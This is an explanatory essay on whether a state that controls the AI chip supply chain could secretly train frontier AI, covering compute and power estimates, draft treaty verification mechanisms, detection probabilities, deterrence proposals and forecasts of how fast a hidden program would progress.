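# Could a state that controls the supply of AI chips train advanced AI in secret?

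## What frontier training requires, and what a controlling state would hold

Governments that wanted to limit or ban the most advanced AI would most likely do so by controlling hardware. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable yet built, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Only a few companies can make those chips, and inspectors can count them, unlike ideas or software. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one such scheme as a treaty, with commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI until someone knows how to build it safely.

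A scheme of this kind could leave one state or agency, the controlling state, in charge of both the AI chip supply chain and the inspections. It would be the hardest party to check. It might train advanced AI itself while stopping everyone else, and hide the effort from other governments, independent researchers, and its own legislature and public. Whether it could keep the program secret depends first on how many chips and how much electricity the program needs, and most of the chips already have owners.

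### Training, chips and data centers

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model does better on a huge body of text or on practice tasks. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, and researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. Once training ends, the developer runs the model to answer users, which is called inference. The same chips can do both training and inference.

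Ordinary processors are too slow for this work, so developers use AI chips, which carry out enormous numbers of multiplications at the same time. Analysts usually count different chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware. The chips sit in data centers, along with the network that connects them, the power supply and the cooling equipment.

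Making an AI chip involves several companies in several countries. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips in the United States, and Huawei designs them in China. The American firms send their designs to TSMC, which makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips. TSMC makes them mostly in Taiwan but is also investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest features onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips.

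Huawei's chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate Chinese supply chain that developed after American export controls restricted the company's access to TSMC. Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei for 2026.

No state controls the whole AI chip supply chain in 2026. The United States comes closest, through its own chip designers and its partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Since October 2022, it has used that position to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

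The chips already in service are distributed even more unevenly. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That estimate includes computing power that Chinese users access remotely.

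Most of this hardware belongs to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the private share of computing performance in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. To become a controlling state, the United States would therefore need legal control of a handful of firms and the cooperation of its partners' suppliers, but it would not need to build much.

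### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

The number of chips and the amount of power that a training run needs can be estimated from its size. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so this estimate assumes that they reach 40% of the rated speed. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds.

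- Work per chip: 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 s ≈ 3.4×10^21 FLOP
- Chips for a 10^26 FLOP run: 10^26 ÷ 3.4×10^21 ≈ 29,000
- Power: 29,000 × 1.5 kW ≈ 44 MW

The figure of 1.5 kW per chip includes about 700 watts for the chip itself, and the rest powers the servers, network and cooling. The figure matches that of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, which Pilz and colleagues put at 200,000 chips and 300 MW, as much power as 250,000 households use. At the same rate, 44 MW is as much as about 37,000 households use.

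A 10^27 FLOP run needs ten times the chips and power of a 10^26 FLOP run, and is about the size of the largest current runs. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, though undisclosed runs may be larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Power with cooling | Comparable to |
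|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.44 MW | The ceiling in the Scher draft |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 44 MW | A fifth of Grok 4 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 146,000 | 220 MW | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 440 MW | GPT-6 Astra |

These figures are approximate and depend on choices such as the length of the run and the arithmetic used. Extending the run to 200 days halves the number of chips needed. So does using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's rated speed and which some developers now seem to prefer. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated 1.3×10^27 FLOP for recent frontier models, assuming 200,000 H100s, 300 MW, three months and 40% of the 8-bit speed. The conversion above gives nearly the same result at the 8-bit speed. A 10^27 FLOP run thus takes roughly 150,000 to 290,000 H100s, depending on the arithmetic.

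The type of chip matters even more for power. Epoch AI estimates 1,246 MW of power for the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 0.84 kW each. For a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW each. Both figures exclude cooling and other overhead, which typically add 20–50%. With that overhead, a 10^26 run would draw roughly 30 to 37 MW on the newest American-designed hardware and 74 to 92 MW on Huawei's, so a state that relied on Chinese chips would have much more electricity to account for.

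The conversion also covers only the final training run. Developers spend heavily on trial runs to find out which methods work, as the Epoch AI researcher Josh You explained in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A covert program that could not copy its methods from elsewhere would have to run these experiments too. However, it could split the 44 MW among several sites through distributed training, in which the sites work on one model over a network.

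Even the larger of these runs is modest by the standards of today's industry. Colossus 2, at 40% of its rated speed, could finish a 10^27 run in about 20 days and a 10^26 run in two. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's list of 99 large AI data centers ranges from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, so a 44 MW facility would be at the very bottom. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, the Epoch AI total that ChinaTalk uses, a 10^26 run needs about one in every 700 of them.

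Whether a run of that size would still be worth hiding depends on whether competitors are still training. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects 2×10^28 FLOP for 2028 models. A covert program that had to keep up with open competitors would soon need millions of chips. Under an effective ban, however, those competitors would have stopped, and the controlling state would only need to surpass the level they had reached.

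### What the draft agreement would put in whose hands

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance notice and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be on site. Many existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Because those already released can't be recalled, the draft would leave these models in use but cap their further training at 10^23 FLOP.

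The ceiling is deliberately set somewhat below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24 FLOP, because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given level of ability requires. Breaking the treaty therefore takes far less compute than training a frontier model. A run just over the limit takes about 290 H100s for 100 days. Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of the rated speed, estimate that it takes 100 H100s for 117 days. A run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra is a thousand times larger than one just over the limit.

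To make the ban checkable, the draft requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) to be in a facility declared by its government. Each state would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate its clusters. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, but would still own them. Monitors would follow each new chip from the fabrication plant to a declared site, and any plant they could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

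The chips would stay in private hands in the countries where they are now, mostly the United States. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have authority over the inspections. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates the monitoring, and either member could veto that body's decisions. Both countries would also do their own verification using their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learns with them.

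On paper, the United States and China are rivals who watch each other, so neither is a controlling state. Other countries can join the agreement and ask for inspections, but initially they have no vote on the council, and the inspectors who approve training runs represent only the United States and China. If the two countries agreed to tolerate each other's programs, or to run one together, they would jointly be the controlling state and every other country would be an outsider.

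Even between the two, the checks have limits. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit at short notice to a suspected site, needs the consent of every council member, including the one under suspicion, although the other side would learn something from a refusal. The inspected state also has a say in who the inspectors are. Military and intelligence data centers may receive lighter physical access and more automated checks. Each government carries out the initial collection of chips on its own territory, under international observation. Scher and colleagues accept that this consolidation may not reassure anyone if a country deliberately undermines its own search, and they list covert state-backed efforts inside the coalition as one way the agreement could fail.

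A controlling state in the full sense could arise if one of the two council members withdrew or collapsed and the other kept the system running. It could also arise without a treaty. The United States and its partners already restrict exports of chips, memory and lithography machines, and they could extend those controls into a worldwide limit on training, with no foreign inspectors checking compliance in the United States. Scher and colleagues propose neither arrangement, but both are simpler to set up than a balanced agreement between rivals because they require less trust.

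### What "unseen" could mean

Some observers could detect a program that others would miss. Under the draft, the United States and China would receive all of the technical body's information, while other members and the public would receive less. A few governments also have capable national technical means, which are ways of watching another state without its permission, such as satellites and intercepted communications. Independent researchers can use commercial satellite images, building permits and company reports, as Epoch AI does to compile its list of data centers. In some countries, the legislature can summon officials and demand budgets. The general public mostly depends on someone in one of these groups speaking up. A controlling state may well be able to hide training from its own voters but not from Beijing.

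Secrecy may have to last longer than the 100 days of a training run, because the program must first acquire chips and prepare a site, and may then have to conceal the finished model for years. Outsiders who hope to stop the program need to discover it before training ends, though a historian would count discovery at any date as a success. Using more chips shortens the run. A 100-day run must overlap at least one of the draft's 90-day register updates, but a 10^26 run on all of Colossus 2 would finish in a weekend.

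Detection also depends on scale, because every method has a threshold below which it no longer reliably finds a program. A bare violation of the draft treaty would need under half a megawatt, while a training run at the present frontier would need several hundred. Showing that outsiders would notice the frontier run therefore doesn't show that they would notice the smaller violation. A few hundred chips in a basement would break the treaty but would be too few to train a model like GPT-6 Astra, so showing that they could be hidden doesn't show that a state could train a frontier model in secret.

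Finally, outsiders may suspect a program without being able to prove it. An intelligence service can act on a hunch, by watching a site more closely or recruiting someone who works there. But the draft calls for "credible information" before a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" before what it calls protective actions, which range up to sabotage and military strikes. A government that publicly accuses a controlling state would also have to persuade third countries, quite possibly without revealing how it knows.

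What outsiders must prove depends on whether the site is declared. Under the draft, a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site is a violation whatever the chips are doing, so finding one is enough to prove a violation. At a declared site the chips are there lawfully, so outsiders would need to know the workload, meaning what the chips are computing. But a data center that answers millions of users looks much the same from the road as one that is training a new model.

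## The view that large-scale training cannot be hidden

Several groups that have worked on AI treaties think a state would struggle to hide the existence of a data center used for frontier training. The state might keep its methods and models secret, but it would also need an industrial plant, which is hard to conceal. Few of these groups write that such training "cannot" be hidden. They usually use the words "likely" and "practical", so the absolute claim is stronger than what most of them have argued.

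### From chips to traces

The argument has four premises:

1. A frontier training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and nothing else can replace them.
2. That many chips need buildings, cooling, tens to hundreds of megawatts of power, and people to install and run them.
3. Buying the chips, putting up the buildings, supplying the power and hiring the staff each leave a separate trace.
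4. The state has to escape every search for as long as the program lasts, while the searchers need to succeed only once.

If all four hold, a large program will very probably come to light, even if each search is fairly weak on its own.

The first two premises have the broadest support. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, lists five properties that make computing power a good target for checks. It is necessary, as the amount used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because large-scale development takes up physical space and resources. It is excludable because governments can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. It is also quantifiable, and it is concentrated in a few companies.

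The board, however, uses "detectable" to mean that compute is "easier to monitor than AI inputs like data and algorithms". A data center can be much easier to find than a file and still escape notice. The board also warns that smugglers may divert chips and that developers may rent capacity in other countries. Its brief supports the first two premises but not the conclusion.

Scher and colleagues call verification practical because AI chips are "expensive and specialized". They apply this to secret state projects too, arguing that "even classified government programs will likely have sourced their chips through traceable channels". Sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers would show who bought what over the previous few years. Power lines, waste heat and a large workforce would give searchers other signs to look for. The number of large sites to check is also limited.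 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity.

Scher and colleagues also rate how useful each method is against clusters of different sizes. For foreign verifiers, they consider satellites and power monitoring very useful against clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 1,000, they consider satellites only somewhat useful and no longer count power monitoring as useful. At 100, they count neither as useful, and the verifiers have to rely mainly on sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring and insiders. The argument is therefore much stronger for a 10^26 FLOP run, which needs 29,000 H100s, than for a run just over the draft treaty's limit, which needs about 290.

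The fourth premise comes from arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states should combine verification tools because each one is imperfect. It quotes George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, who defended the 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union before senators in 1988. Shultz said that no treaty offers absolute verification, and pointed to this treaty's "successive layers of procedures". The report also cites the naval agreements of the early 20th century, which had no inspectors because the parties thought nobody could hide a naval buildup.

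Harack and colleagues think that satellites and intelligence work make it harder for a state to get away with undeclared data centers, but they do not think these methods can reliably show what a rival's computers are doing. Outsiders learn much less by counting data centers than a navy could by counting a rival's battleships, which gave it most of the information it needed. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

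### Ten ways to look

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early catalog of ten search methods, sorted by whose cooperation each one needs.

| Method | What searchers would look for | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling units and heat | Nobody's |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, contractors or neighbors | Nobody's |
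| Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large cluster | Nobody's |
| Customs data analysis | Unexplained imports of chips or equipment | Nobody's |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments for AI hardware | Nobody's |
| Data center inspections | Chip identifiers, activity logs, training records | The suspected state's |
| Chip factory inspections | The number and type of chips made | The suspected state's |
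| AI developer inspections | Code, documents, staff interviews | The suspected state's |
| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Chipmaking countries' |
| Chip-based reporting | Chips at work on banned tasks | Chipmaking countries' |

Five of the ten methods work without the suspect's consent, and Wasil and colleagues count all five as national technical means. The two methods built into chips need more research, and chips already in use lack them. Wasil and colleagues list a way to evade every one of the ten. They put their hope in a "Swiss cheese" model, which combines methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another.

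The precedents cited for the five consent-free methods suggest that the methods differ in how independent they are. In two of the precedents, outsiders checked on China without being invited. For remote sensing, a private group used commercial images to spot new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. For energy monitoring, economists compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption.

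The other three precedents are American agencies enforcing American law. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information brings in. The State Department checks who ends up with American defense exports, and the Treasury's financial crimes unit collects banks' reports of suspicious payments. If the United States were the suspect, these would be its own agencies. Foreign governments could build their own versions, but they would not start with the same records or legal powers.

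Later catalogs are longer but add little that works from outside the country being monitored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups more than 20 mechanisms into six "largely independent" layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. It describes only national intelligence as possibly feasible for one country acting alone, and calls its effectiveness unclear. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, one of which targets covert projects. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize" their own means of monitoring compute, which suggests that the agencies do not yet have such monitoring working well.

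### How the layers add up

The fourth premise is a claim about probability, so a simple calculation can help test it. Suppose outsiders have five independent channels, such as the five consent-free methods, and each has a 30% chance per year of revealing the program. Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers here and below are only illustrative.

- All five miss it: 0.7^5 ≈ 0.17
- At least one finds it: 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, or 83%

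If the suspect runs two of the channels, perhaps because its own customs service and financial regulator hold the relevant records, those two will report nothing.

- The other three miss it: 0.7^3 ≈ 0.34
- At least one finds it: 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, or 66%

The argument is most impressive in this case. Each detection channel is more likely to miss the program than to find it, and the suspect state controls two of them, yet the program has only a one-in-three chance of going undetected for a year. The chance of detection reaches 88% after two years.

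Those totals depend on more than the 30%, though. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Five channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough, over a year | 83% | 66% |
| The search lasts only 100 days | 39% | 25% |
| A 20% chance that all channels fail together | 72% | 60% |
| Two channels must agree, over a year | 47% | 22% |

If there is nothing to notice until training starts, the 100-day row applies, and each channel has about a 9% chance of success. Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that buying chips and building a site take much longer than the training run, which gives searchers more time. This reply is weaker if the controlling state already operates large data centers.

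Correlated failures are harder to dismiss. A single convincing explanation for a site could account for its power use, heat and buildings at once. The channels would then not be independent, because a miss by one would make misses by the others more likely. The third row assumes a 20% chance of such a shared failure. Each channel's success rate is 37.5% in the other cases, which keeps its overall rate at 30%. The total for five channels still falls from 83% to 72%. If the channels always succeeded or failed together, the total would be 30%, the same as for one channel.

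A longer search raises the probability of detection if each year brings a separate chance of success. But if the same explanation keeps working, another year of searching adds nothing. With a 20% chance of a permanent shared failure, the probability of detection is at most 80%, however long the search lasts.

A government that has to persuade others may need two channels that point to the same site. The last row shows that with three channels, this happens only 22% of the time. The premise that searchers need to succeed only once therefore holds for raising suspicion, but much less so for supporting a public accusation.

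Adding layers also helps only on the routes they cover. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route with the lowest risk, so that route sets the overall chance of detection. Suppose that all five channels can reveal an undeclared site but only two can reveal a banned run inside a declared one. If each channel has a 30% chance of detection, the state faces an 83% chance of detection at an undeclared site and 51% at a declared one, so it would choose the declared site. Another satellite would raise the chance of finding an undeclared site, but the overall chance of detection would stay at 51%.

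### Rivals who have to see each other

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a separate argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which assumes that states can detect each other's large-scale training without a treaty. They expect rival powers to sabotage any state that seeks dominance through AI, and they expect the threat of sabotage to discourage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

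A state that learns through espionage of a rival's threatening project could respond with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on the data centers. It could act without waiting for other states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a giant project in the desert would be "easily observed by satellite", and they propose mutual observation and inspections to keep the standoff stable.

The scheme assumes that large projects are visible, so it can't be evidence that they are. A threat to sabotage a project deters nobody if the rival making it won't learn of the project in time. The scheme does add a motive for detection, because a government that fears being permanently overtaken will search hard. That government needs to convince only itself before it acts, so one good signal is more useful to it than to an inspector who has to convince others.

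Critics have focused on this dependence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than the proposal allows for. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives two examples of great powers misjudging a competitor: the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the shock at how cheaply the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its models. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, objects to "unclear and unmonitorable red lines". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, maintaining the central claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead.

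These objections weaken the deterrence scheme more than they weaken the four premises. They mostly concern how close a rival is to superintelligence, which is hard to judge even when its laboratories are in plain view. DeepSeek, for example, was a known company whose efficiency surprised people. Under a ban with a register of sites, outsiders who found a large undeclared cluster would not have to judge how advanced the program was, but they would face the same difficulty at a declared site.

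The deterrence scheme is more independent of the suspected state than most of the other searches, because the rival owns its satellites and directs its own spies. The case for detection assumes that the other searchers are equally independent. Sales records are a separate channel only if someone outside the controlling state keeps them or can check them against another source. A whistleblower needs to reach someone who will not report back to the program's managers, and inspectors whom the controlling state appoints and pays are hardly a separate channel. The 83% figure holds only for five searchers who do not depend on the suspected state for their information, access or jobs.

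## The view that a hidden program is possible but would be small and slow

Even two rivals that audit each other carefully would probably lose track of some chips. In *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, the AI Futures Project accepts this and estimates how much a cheater could achieve with the missing chips. The forecasting group's executive director is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

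The scenario follows Plan A, the policy the group recommends. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at everything. Unlike the Scher draft, Plan A lets companies continue frontier training, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. Chip production continues, and all AI research becomes public. The group wanted a deal that would survive even if each side cheated as much as it could, so it had to estimate what China could do in secret. It concluded that China could probably hide a program, but that it would take the program more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

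Brendan Halstead led this part of the modeling, according to Timewell. Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, the day after the release, that many on the team "had different intuitions" about covert programs and that they were still substantially uncertain.

### How many chips could go missing

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the deal's controls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The controls resemble those in the Scher draft. Auditors follow new chips from the factory, and the two governments trace existing chips through sales records. They move nearly all of the existing chips into licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing.

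Under these controls, a cheater has to set chips aside before the auditors arrive. The group estimates that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval). The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It also counts a diversion as successful if the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence" of it, so a program could count as hidden even if American intelligence strongly suspected it.

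In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly ten times the current total, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch that follows a Chinese covert program, the AI Futures Project gives the program about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. In Alexander's summary, the two governments fail to trace 1.5% of chips, or about 3 million, which is slightly above the top of the range and so closer to a worst case than to an expected one. China may also have a head start, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

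A program with half a million chips would be small only by the standards of 2029. By the conversion used earlier for H100s, the chips would draw about 750 MW and could finish a 10^27 FLOP run, the size of GPT-6 Astra's, in 58 days. So on this view, a state might secretly train a model as large as the best of 2026, but its program could not overtake the legal ones in the 2030s.

The risk of detection limits the program's size at the start, because a larger diversion would leave clearer evidence. The covert branch assumes that outsiders can catch the program only while it is diverting chips, but the AI Futures Project thinks they would very likely find a program of 500,000 H100-equivalents even after that, once it was running. The group is more sure of its expectation that by 2040, lie detectors and tools that check AI workloads without exposing secrets will make the United States very confident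 that no such program exists. The branch is therefore a stress test of the deal, and the group expects a real program to do worse than the one it describes.

### How compute becomes speed

One reader was baffled by the slow pace of the covert program in one branch of Plan A. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before companies in an unrestrained race would have reached superintelligence, yet the covert program seemed to need until about 2044 to get there. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert program would have far less of it than a typical project. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research and development.

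The group has a model of how much a developer slows down when it loses compute. Its central estimate, as Larsen reports it, is that a tenfold cut makes the intelligence explosion take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The intelligence explosion is the period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The reasoning behind the estimate has four steps:

1. Capability depends on effective compute: all the FLOP that a developer has spent on training, weighted by how efficient its methods were at the time. A developer that loses chips keeps the models it has already trained.
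2. With a tenth of the chips, the developer adds effective compute at a tenth of the previous rate.
3. Its methods go on improving, though more slowly, because it has fewer chips for experiments. Each new FLOP becomes more valuable, so progress recovers part of its earlier speed.
4. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A developer with few chips needs better methods than its rivals to reach the same capability, so it has to find more of these harder improvements.

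Two quantities determine the result. Let r be the factor by which research effort falls when compute falls tenfold. Let β measure how quickly new ideas become harder to find: at β = 1, doubling the efficiency of the methods halves the rate at which the same effort improves them further. If the number of chips then stays fixed, the slowdown N is

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

- If ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), N = r.
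- If they get harder extremely fast (β is very large), N approaches 10.
- With r = 2.5 and β = 1, N = √25 = 5.
- With r = 2.5 and β = 1.7, N ≈ 6.

The group has used about 2.5 for r in related work, drawing on interviews and surveys. The values of β here are only illustrative. Nobody has observed a frontier developer losing nine-tenths of its chips, so the estimate of 6 comes from simulations with uncertain inputs. Larsen says most of the uncertainty is about how fast AI software is improving now.

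The true slowdown could well be larger. In the model, training is one continuous run, but real developers sometimes have to start over, which delays a small program more than a large one. But the simulated slowdown falls to about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can take over coding.

The slowdown compounds under this formula, so a program with a hundredth of the compute progresses 36 times slower. The table applies the formula to hidden programs of different sizes, assuming that the leading company in a race would have 25 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the 100 million used for research. The interval covers only the uncertainty in the slowdown factor.

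| Share of world compute hidden | H100-equivalents | Years to match one year of the leader's progress | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 43 | 14–78 |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 21 | 8–34 |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 5.5 | 3.3–7.2 |
| 5% | 10 million | 2 | 1.6–2.3 |

The covert branch's delay of more than a decade falls within the interval for 500,000 H100-equivalents, toward the faster end. That is plausible because the table assumes the program discovers every new method itself, while in Plan A the program can read everyone else's research. But the delay depends heavily on the size of the hoard, and at the top of the group's own range it is only five or six years. Astral Codex Ten pairs a hidden 1.5% with a delay of more than a decade, but by this rough conversion, a decade's delay fits a much smaller hoard.

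A slow program also gives searchers more time. Suppose they have a 10% chance each year of finding a program that lasts 12 years, and that each year's chance is independent of the others. They then have a 72% chance of finding it before it finishes. A program ten times larger would finish in two years, so it would be easier to catch overall only if its extra buildings, power and staff raised the annual chance above 47%.

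The covert program must also overtake competitors who are still improving their AI. Plan A lets legal developers build AI at the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s, and the world's stock of chips keeps growing while the hidden stock does not. If the covert program reached the level of 2031 a few years late, legal developers would already have AI that good.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness is Plan A's openness. If all AI research is public, a covert program can use every new method without having to develop it. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and gives it as a main reason for seeking progress through more computing power rather than better algorithms, since a hidden program can copy an algorithm but not a data center. Some methods are also hard to transfer, such as huge libraries of training tasks, software designed around particular hardware, and techniques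 that work only at large scale. The group also expects companies to invest less in new algorithms if they have to publish them.

The strength of this reply depends on how much regulators can slow algorithmic progress. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed on a podcast that slowing it would require regulation and not just transparency. A commenter who imagined the agencies as understaffed and overwhelmed by complaints doubted that they could slow progress more than twofold. If that is right, the covert program would keep getting better methods, and the decade would shrink. In the extreme case, someone might publish a method that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and the number of hidden chips would then be a poor measure of the danger.

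Another reader put the group's median estimate for a secret program at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and argued that this was far too much. The reader estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of one H100, so the program could run more than a million simulated minds, or fewer at much higher speed, and set them to work on AI research. The group answered that the estimate did not yet account for detection, and that Plan A deliberately limits algorithms because, unlike compute, they spread to covert programs.

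The brain comparison shows that 1.5 million chips might be enough for someone who could use them as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons. Nobody currently knows how to do that, so the objection is another reason to worry about better algorithms, but it adds little to the case against the group's chip estimates.

Chips also wear out. One commenter believed that most fail after about five years of use, which would hurt a program that could not buy replacements. If half of the chips failed every five years, a stock of 500,000 would shrink to 125,000 after ten years, but the program would still get a little over half of the computing it had planned for the decade. If nearly all failed at around five years, a program that needed more than ten years would never finish. Wear therefore strengthens the group's conclusion, perhaps decisively, as long as the auditors can keep new chips from reaching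 the program.

The case that a hidden program would be small and slow is weaker under plans that cut the world's supply of chips. Some readers proposed destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines needed to replace them, so that nobody could race if the deal broke down. The AI Futures Project called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but noted that a hidden stock of chips becomes more valuable when others are destroyed. About 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little advantage in Plan A, but in a world without a chip industry, that owner might improve its algorithms 10- or 100-fold during the 2030s and come within a few years of automating AI research, with no legal competitor.

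The commenter who had proposed that states blow up their own lithography machines was less worried, and argued that states that had done so would be frightened of AI and unlikely to cheat. If one did cheat, the commenter thought espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing it, and bombing would probably follow. Even a successful program would need robots and factories to turn its AI into military power, and other states would notice them because the world would have few of either. Another participant replied that each side would still gain from secretly exceeding the agreed limit on AI, however low it was. The group said it was not obvious how such a world would turn out.

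Copying existing models may matter as much as having chips. A covert program that stole a legal developer's finished model would skip much of the slow work in the table. It could also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Larsen lists both among the open problems. Plan A assumes that the two governments can eventually agree on whether theft is preventable, and that they stay paused until then.

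### When one party does all the auditing

All these estimates are for rivals that check each other. A state that controlled the chip supply would do all the auditing itself, and most of the model's inputs would change.

| Input | Two rivals auditing each other | A controlling state |
|---|---|---|
| Chips missing at the start | 0.1–1.4%, limited by the other side's auditors and records | No limit from audits |
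| New chips | The other side's auditors follow them from the factory | The state can divert more every year |
| Evidence of cheating | Goes to a rival with every reason to look | Goes to the state itself |
| Other developers' models | The program must steal or distill them | The state's inspectors may already have access |
| Competitors | Legal developers keep advancing | A ban may have stopped them |
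| Link from compute to speed | A tenfold cut means a sixfold slowdown | The same |

Having less compute would still slow a hidden program's research, whoever enforces the rules, but a controlling state would not necessarily face a long delay. If it could hide 10 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, it would need about two years to match one year of a leading company's progress. Plan A's model cannot show whether a state could hide that many, because the model's 1.4% ceiling depends on auditors whom the controlling state has replaced with its own.

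The fact that chips wear out is also no longer reassuring, because a state that supervises the factories can replace the ones that fail and add to its hoard. The program no longer has to rely on the chips it set aside in a single year.

Even a slow program may be fast enough under a ban, because its legal competitors would have stopped. A state that controls the chip supply could start from the last public models and take the 21 years shown in the table for a hoard of 500,000 chips, as long as nobody discovered the program and the ban held.

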